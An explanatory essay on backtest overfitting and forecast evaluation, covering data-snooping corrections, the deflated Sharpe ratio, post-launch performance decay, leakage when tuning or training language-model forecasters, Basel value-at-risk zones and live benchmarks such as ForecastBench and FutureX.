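The method needs the results of every model tried, including the discarded ones. White points out that researchers could continue one another's searches without sharing their models if they passed on the best result so far, the best result from each artificial period and the settings that generated those periods. When earlier researchers left no such record, a tester can try to reconstruct the search. Sullivan, Timmermann and White did this in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*. They started from a published study of 26 trading rules, expanded the set to represent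 the rules that others might have tried, and applied them all to 100 years of daily data on the Dow Jones index.

#### The probability of backtest overfitting

In their second paper, Bailey and colleagues test the selection procedure instead of the selected strategy. They cut the record of every version's returns into blocks of time. For every way of dividing the blocks into halves, they pick the version that did best on one half and find its rank on the other. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions in which that version ranks below the median on the other half.

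For example, suppose a researcher tried four versions, and the record has four blocks. The table gives the profit in each block.

| Version | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Version A has the highest total, so an ordinary backtest would select it. There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks for selection and leave the other two for testing. In the three that use block 1 for selection, A wins and then comes last in testing. In the other three, B wins and then comes second. The probability of overfitting is therefore 3/6, or 50 percent. Real applications use more blocks. In the software tool fynance, *pbo* uses 16 by default, which gives 12,870 divisions.

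Independent worthless strategies also score 50 percent on average, because a win on one half does not help predict performance on the other. *Backtesting and Validation*, a teaching text, recommends rejecting a strategy that scores above 5 percent.

A strategy can have a low probability of overfitting and still lose money. If every version loses, but one always loses least because it trades least, the probability is zero. The measure also depends on which versions the researcher includes. Adding obviously bad ones lowers the median, which makes the winner look more reliable. Adding them tends to make White's test stricter, though, because a bad version with volatile results could come out best by luck.

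#### The deflated Sharpe ratio

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado also proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio, which needs less information. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the one that the best of *N* worthless strategies would be expected to show, instead of with zero. The formula is

Φ((*S* − *S*₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *skew* × *S* + (*kurtosis* − 1)/4 × *S*²)),

where *S* is the winner's ratio per period, *S*₀ the expected best from luck, *T* the number of periods, and Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. Skewness and kurtosis describe how lopsided the returns are and how often they are extreme. To find *S*₀, the tester multiplies the expected best in standard errors by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials.

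Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months, and its returns are normally distributed. In monthly terms, *S* is 0.433, and *S*₀ is 0.327 if the trials differed only by luck. The deflated ratio is 0.78, whereas comparing *S* with zero instead of *S*₀ would give 0.999. If the researcher reports only ten trials, the same returns give an *S*₀ of 0.203 and a deflated ratio of 0.95, the usual threshold for significance.

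The result is closer to one minus a p-value than to the "selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill" described in *Backtesting and Validation*. A result of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95 percent chance that the strategy works, because that chance also depends on how rare working strategies are.

All three corrections depend on the number of trials, which Bailey and colleagues say published backtests almost never state. They add that researchers who want tenure or investors' money have little reason to reveal it. Reusing a holdout doesn't solve the problem. If each worthless strategy has a 5 percent chance of passing the holdout, a researcher who tests 20 of them on it has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass.

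### What happened after launch

Three studies compare backtests with later results.

Wiecki and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 trading algorithms written and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform. Each had at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio. Backtest measures of risk, such as volatility, predicted their later values much better.

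The first result is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even backtests that gave each true ratio exactly would explain only about 11 percent of the variation in the six-month ratios. Algorithms that their authors had backtested more often later fell further short of their backtested results, which is stronger evidence of overfitting. Quantopian could count the backtests because they ran on its own computers.

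*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) examined 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and marketed to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73 percent lower after launch than in its backtest, so a backtested ratio of 1.2 would typically become about 0.3. The fall was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. This points to overfitting, since complex strategies have more settings to tune. But some decline would have occurred even without tuning, because banks market the strategies with the best backtests.

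#### Overfitting and other causes of decline

A strategy can also stop working because other investors copy it, or because the market changes. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) used the delay between research and publication to separate some of these causes. They studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had found to predict share returns. They measured the return of a portfolio based on each characteristic in three periods: the years the original paper had studied, the years between then and publication, and the years after publication.

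Compared with the first period, returns were 26 percent lower in the second and 58 percent lower in the third. Few investors knew about the finding in the second period, so most of the 26 percent drop should come from overfitting or changes in the market. McLean and Pontiff treat that drop as an upper limit on the effect of data snooping. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers and traded on them. Returns remained higher among shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where copying a strategy is harder, which supports this explanation.

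The 26 percent fall is also a reason to be less pessimistic about published findings. Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted hundreds of supposed predictors of share returns and argued that most such findings are probably false. They proposed raising the usual threshold from two standard errors to three. But if most of the 97 predictors had been pure luck and the rest no stronger than average, returns should have fallen by more than half before publication. Snooping probably inflated these academic results less than the backtests of the banks' products, although the comparison is rough because one study measured returns and the other Sharpe ratios.

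### Searches that nobody counts

#### Choosing where the test starts

A researcher with only one model can still search for a favourable result by moving the date that separates the training data from the test period. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how this affects a test that should wrongly favour the larger of two models 5 percent of the time. If the researcher tries every split between 10 and 90 percent of the record and reports the best result, the error rate rises to 15 percent when the larger model has one extra predictor, and to nearly 22 percent when it has five. With one extra predictor, the best p-value must be below 1.3 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level.

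False positives are most likely when the split comes late and leaves a short test period. Trying only the splits between 80 and 90 percent of the record is enough to raise the false positive rate above 10 percent. Real relationships are easier to detect with an early split, so a very short test period needs a good justification.

Their example uses the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds to predict monthly US share returns from 1926 to 2010. Test periods starting at different dates between 1934 and 2002 gave test statistics from −6.77, which favours a forecast of constant returns, to +2.01, which favours the model.

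Researchers can also choose the length of a rolling estimation window. Studies of exchange rates have used windows as different as 10 and 26 years. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated records of 200 observations in which neither of two models was better. Trying every window from 30 to 170 observations and keeping the best result produced a "significant" difference 17.5 to 25.3 percent of the time, depending on the test, instead of the intended 5 percent. Trying just five windows raised the rate above 13 percent.

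Rossi and Inoue propose running the test for every window and comparing the largest statistic with a threshold that accounts for choosing the largest. For two unrelated models, that threshold is about 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96.

Accounting for the search can also strengthen a finding. With the 120-month window from an earlier study, a model based on interest-rate rules beat the no-change forecast for the currencies of Canada and the UK. Using their method, Rossi and Inoue found more evidence in favour of such models, mostly at shorter windows, so a single arbitrary window can hide a real relationship. They warn that their correction doesn't cover the further search involved in choosing countries and models.

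#### Remembering the crisis

A builder can overfit before running any backtests. Someone designing a trading system in 2026 knows that banks collapsed in 2008 and that markets crashed in March 2020. The builder may add a rule that sells when lending between banks falls sharply, and the system will survive 2008 on the first try. The log will record only one trial, although the builder has in effect rejected designs that would have failed in 2008.

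Bailey and colleagues argue that any experienced researcher knows how markets behaved during the reserved period and may use this knowledge without noticing. No formula can correct for this, because nobody can count the designs that a builder never wrote down. Asking a language model to design the system doesn't help, since its training text also describes that period.

#### Tuning prompts

Developers of language-model forecasters try different prompts, search tools, models, and numbers of answers to average. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good prompts on 200 questions, and each prompt's Brier score has a standard error of 0.007. The best-scoring prompt will appear about 0.013 better than the average prompt by luck.

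Revising a prompt step by step can inflate the score more. Suppose each change moves the forecasts by about ten percentage points in a random direction, which again gives a standard error of 0.007, and the developer keeps only the changes that improve the score. The expected gain per step is 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.0028, so after ten steps the score will have improved by about 0.028 without any gain in skill. That would look like substantial progress, but it would disappear on new questions.

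The usual protection is to tune on one set of questions and score the final system once on another. All the tuning questions should resolve before the as-of date of the test questions, so that no later information influences the developer's choices. Current models have only a few months of events after their training cutoffs, and this rule splits those months between tuning and testing.

### Training on past questions

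Developers can also train the model itself on past questions, rewarding it for accurate forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that this leaks information from one training question to another. Suppose all the training questions have an as-of date of 1 January 2024. One is about who will win the US presidential election in November, and the next is about who will win the primaries that choose the parties' candidates. After the model has trained on the first answer, its weights contain information about the winner, who must also have won a primary. Its forecast for the second question is no longer a forecast from January, and the training rewards it for remembering the election result.

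Sorting the questions by the date they resolved removes this leak but not the other one. By the time the model reaches the November question, it has trained on the results of the primaries and everything else that resolved up to October, even though the question is posed as if it were January. Training then teaches it to forecast a few days or weeks ahead, whatever the stated horizon.

Under a stricter procedure, the developer collects forecasts for every question with the same as-of date before training on any of the answers. The next batch's as-of date must then fall after all the earlier questions have resolved, much like the gap a tester leaves between training and test data. With a one-year horizon, this allows only one batch a year. Paleka and colleagues would like a way to penalise memorisation, so that a model learns to forecast without learning what happened, but they don't offer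 one.

A test can still give a valid score for a system trained on past questions if the test questions' as-of dates fall after the last training outcome. The leak mainly makes the scores during training misleading and the training less useful for long horizons.

### A research protocol

Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz set out rules for avoiding these errors in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2018). Under these rules, researchers should have an economic reason for a strategy before testing it, and should record every variable and combination they try. They should fix the test period, the treatment of outliers and any data transformations in advance. They should also include trading costs, prefer simple models, and not adjust a model after seeing its results on the reserved data. Arnott and his coauthors doubt that reserved data are ever truly unseen, because researchers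 lived through the period they cover.

They also warn about trials that never took place. Suppose a researcher has good reasons to test any of 20 variables, happens to start with one that works, and stops. The log contains one trial, but if the first variable had failed, the researcher would have tried others until one worked. The result therefore needs a stricter threshold than a single planned test.

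Outsiders can check whether researchers followed some of these rules. They can recalculate results with trading costs, move the start of the test period or ask for the returns of every version. Bailey and colleagues suggest that journal editors and investors could demand an estimate of the probability of overfitting with each backtest. But a researcher can leave failed versions out of the returns they hand over, or invent an economic reason after finding the result. A platform that runs the backtests itself, as Quantopian did, can count them without relying on researchers' honesty, but it can't count any that a researcher ran elsewhere first.

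Within a firm, managers have more control, and the protocol recommends that they reward careful research whether or not the strategy works. A researcher who earns a bonus only for successful backtests has a reason to keep testing strategies until one succeeds.

The strongest rule is to commit to a strategy publicly and then test it on new data. Bailey and colleagues describe how Leinweber and Sisk presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the following six months of data. Nobody could have tuned the strategy on those months. However, six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio with any precision, and the method works only if researchers report every strategy they register, since announcing 100 strategies and later mentioning only the best would repeat the newsletter scam.

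## From past scores to future performance

A backtest may still be a poor guide to next year even if the developer dates every input correctly, chooses the questions fairly, collects plenty of outcomes and tests only one version of the system. The score describes the test period. It carries over only if the relationships the system relies on persist, the system stays as well informed as it was during the test, and people do not change their behaviour because of its forecasts.

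### Relationships that stop working

A forecast breakdown occurs when a model forecasts significantly worse than its fit to earlier data suggested. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published a test for this in 2009. The tester fits the model to an early stretch of data and subtracts its average squared error there from each later squared error. These differences, called surprise losses, average about zero if nothing has changed.

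Suppose a model's mean squared error is 1.0 over the 100 quarters used to estimate it and 1.7 over the next 25. The average surprise loss is 0.7. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, a squared error has a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the statistic is

0.7 / (1.41 × √(1/100 + 1/25)) = 2.2,

which is above the usual threshold of 1.96.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to the Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment. They found a breakdown in its forecasts of US inflation, which they linked to inflation's volatility and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. The link to Federal Reserve policy is plausible, because a central bank that raises rates whenever low unemployment is likely to push up prices will weaken the relationship between unemployment and inflation.

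A significant result doesn't prove that the model is at fault. Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, point out that errors can also grow because the economy has become more volatile, which would hurt rival models too. An overfitted model produces surprise losses even when conditions are stable, so the tester may need to subtract a correction for overfitting.

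The test can also miss a breakdown if the tester separates the two periods at the wrong date. If the error in the example rose to 1.7 only for the last 12 of the 25 quarters, the statistic would fall to about 1.1. Perron and Yamamoto therefore search over many dates and allow for more than one change. In their simulations, some versions of the test became less likely to detect a change as the change grew larger. They also advise estimating the model only once. Re-estimating it usually gives better forecasts, but it also lets the model adapt to the change, which hides the change from the test.

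### Models whose knowledge ages

An economist can re-estimate a small model every quarter, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed after its release. Dai, Teehan and Ren generated questions from daily news and found that language models became less accurate as their training text aged, even when they could read retrieved news articles. The size of the decline is hard to interpret because a small model could answer many of the questions from their wording alone.

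The recency effect that Zhang and Stadie measured is better evidence, because four of their five models did worse on later questions even though every question resolved after the models' cutoffs.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li and colleagues found no such decline when six models answered 3,000 Polymarket questions without searching. All six scored better on questions that resolved after June 2025 than on those that resolved by the end of 2024. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.030 better and the larger 0.021 better, although both had a cutoff of October 2023 and should have been more out of date by then. The later questions were probably easier, which could hide a decline. Li and colleagues didn't break the scores down by time since the cutoff.

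Suppose a system's Brier score is 0.180 in the first month after its cutoff and worsens by 0.004 a month. A backtest on the first three months gives 0.184, but if people use the system from month 7 to month 18, its average score is 0.226. Search can supply some of the news from after the cutoff, but Eliseev and Seleznev warn that the background may still be incomplete. A tester can reduce the error in the backtest's estimate by reporting scores by months since the cutoff and comparing those months with the ones in which people will use the system.

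### Forecasts that change the outcome

In a backtest of a trading strategy, the recorded prices don't respond to the strategy's orders. In a real market, a large purchase pushes the price up before the buyer has finished. By a common rule of thumb, the price moves by the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading volume. For a stock with a volatility of 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2 percent, and an order for 9 percent moves it by about 0.6 percent. A strategy with an expected gain of 0.4 percent per trade could therefore make money with small orders and lose it with large ones. A backtest that leaves out this cost would show the same 0.4 percent gain for both.

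Recording forecasts in advance doesn't solve this problem unless somebody acts on them. On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch used its agents to predict sales, profit margins and payments to shareholders for each S&P 500 company. It built a paper portfolio that bought the most undervalued shares and sold short an equal value of the most overvalued ones. By May 2026 the portfolio had returned 26.6 percent, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. The outcomes could not have leaked into the forecasts, and the ratio is nearly three standard errors above zero. But the record covers only nine months, and paper trades don't affect prices.

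Warnings can change outcomes too. Suppose a system gives an 80 percent chance that a region's hospitals will run out of beds. In a backtest on a past winter when nobody gave a warning, the beds ran out, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04. In live use, officials read the forecast and postpone operations, and the beds don't run out. The same forecast scores 0.64, although it may have been right about what would have happened without it. A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts, as when a public forecast that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money.

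The historical record also includes the effects of warnings that people did receive. The death toll of a past hurricane reflects the evacuations that forecasters prompted at the time. A backtest can show that a new system would have predicted the storm's path a day earlier, but not how many more people would have evacuated.

### How regulators score banks' risk forecasts

Banks use "backtesting" to mean checking forecasts they have already issued, so it is a live test in the sense used here. Each trading day, a bank states its 99 percent value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. Under rules from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, the bank then counts how often its losses exceeded the stated amount over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model averages 2.5 exceedances over that period.

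The rules sort the counts into a green zone (0 to 4), a yellow zone (5 to 9) and a red zone (10 or more). In the 1996 version, a bank in the green zone multiplied its value at risk by 3 to find the capital it had to hold. The multiplier was 3.4 to 3.85 in the yellow zone and 4 in the red zone. Later rules kept the zones but lowered the multipliers.

If exceedances are independent and each day has a probability *p* of one, the chance of exactly *k* in 250 days is

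C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 0.01, and the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceedances are 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent. They add up to 89.2 percent, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8 percent of the time.

| True daily chance of exceeding the limit | Green | Yellow | Red |
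|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model whose limit fails 2 percent of the time, twice as often as it should, has a 44 percent chance of passing. A correct model has a 68 percent chance of at least one penalty over ten separate years. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. If penalties began at seven exceedances, a correct model would be penalized in only 1.4 percent of years, but the model with a 2 percent failure rate would pass 76 percent of the time.

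Large losses cluster in crises, so the independence assumption often fails. The count also ignores timing, so four exceedances in one week give the same result as four spread over a year. A bank that always overstates its risk will pass, although it has to hold more capital.

### Live benchmarks for language models

#### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which collects AI systems' forecasts on questions that are still open. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data and code, describes rounds of 500 questions. Half come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half use templates to ask about data series such as share prices. The institute builds each set ten days before the forecasts are due and shows forecasters the market price from that day. It stores the forecasts and scores them as the questions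 resolve. A system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

Systems answer different sets of questions, so their scores need an adjustment for difficulty. For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's squared error. It averages these differences, adds back the market's average squared error, and converts the resulting score into a Brier Index, (1 − √score) × 100. Always answering 50 percent gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. On 11 August 2026, the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had an average difference of −0.0173 on market questions. The market's average squared error was 0.0769, so their index was (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6.

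This index can change even when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, yet their market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, because newer questions raised the market's average error.

#### AI systems against superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, with an index of 76.6 in August. In a preliminary ranking, seventeen submissions placed above the superforecasters on questions about data series.

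A high p-value doesn't establish equal performance, since a small sample can hide a real difference. The human record on market questions comes from 39 superforecasters and only 57 resolved questions. The AI systems answered different questions in later rounds, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

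Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with so many systems entering, one may eventually beat the human score by chance. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result.

Metaculus avoids an outdated human baseline by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.94). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. These results strengthen the evidence from ForecastBench that the best AI systems have nearly caught up with skilled people.

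This parity applies to the usual kinds of question. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well it extends to other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

#### Copying the market

Live tests prevent forecasters from learning the outcome early, but not from copying other people's forecasts. Without the market price, ForecastBench's baseline models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions, about the same as always answering 50 percent. With the price in the prompt, the median rose to 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

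Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market, while none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price forecasters were shown, although the essay says it used the price they were shown. In a separate count, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than copying the older price.

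Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark in 2024, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it had already done well on this leaderboard, at least partly on the same questions.

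Two good forecasters will often agree, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters could see the price too. But a system that mostly repeats the market price may have little to offer on a question that has no market, and it would share the market's mistakes. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example from the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung towards a halt in the Federal Reserve's rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

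Removing the market price from the prompt doesn't stop a system from using human forecasts, because it can search for the price or learn people's forecasts during training. Paleka and colleagues point to a Manifold question about AI and the International Math Olympiad, on which people had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. They recommend giving every system the market price and measuring how much the system improves on it. ForecastBench's market score comes close to this.

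The mix of questions also limits what a past score can show about future performance. In an early version of ForecastBench, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. By Dominus's count, half of the market questions now have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, so their outcomes already look nearly certain. A good average score on such a set may be weak evidence of performance on questions whose outcomes are less certain.

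#### FutureX

FutureX publishes new questions every week and collects answers on Wednesdays. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), the questions have four levels of difficulty, from a choice among a few options to open-ended questions about volatile quantities. The levels count for 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the score. A language model grades open-ended answers, and close numerical answers can earn partial credit. Systems submit answers instead of probabilities, so the score doesn't measure whether their confidence is justified.

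Chai and colleagues entered a system in which one model plans several lines of research, others pursue them, and another combines the results. It ranked fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive rounds in April and May 2026, and led the official eight-week ranking on 17 June. Such swings are a reason not to judge a system on one week. The rankings they report compare AI systems with each other, not with people.

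### Systems tested both ways

GDPNow's backtest and live errors were almost equal, whereas the trading strategies that banks marketed did much worse after launch than in their backtests. There is less evidence about language models.

In 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety presented a language-model system as a superhuman forecaster. On 177 past Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, reports that the system beat the crowd only after the researchers rescaled its probabilities but not the crowd's. Its unscaled score was 0.0999. The review also reports an informal check in which the result didn't hold on other questions. Even the published gap of 0.0018 is probably too small to distinguish from chance. If the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the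 standard error over 177 questions is 0.011. In live tests on Metaculus in the quarter when the system was presented, professional forecasters beat the bots by a significant 11.3 points, though those bots were different systems.

In a more direct comparison, Chai and colleagues scored five methods in a backtest on 61 past FutureX questions, using their filter against leaks, and compared the results with the methods' live scores from one week of May 2026. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92, which they take as evidence that the backtest is a reliable substitute for live testing.

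The correlation of 0.92 is encouraging but rests on little data. The 11 points come from repeated backtests of only five methods, and all runs of a method share one live score. With five independent observations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.2 to 0.99. Four of the five methods used the same model, GPT-5.4.

A high correlation also doesn't show the size of the gap, because a backtest could add 20 points to every score and still rank the methods correctly. The live week had different questions from the backtest, so the difference between the two scores wouldn't measure the gap either. A tester could measure it by storing a system's live forecasts and, after the questions resolve, backtesting the same unchanged system on the same questions. The average difference between the two sets of scores would estimate how much the backtest distorts the result.
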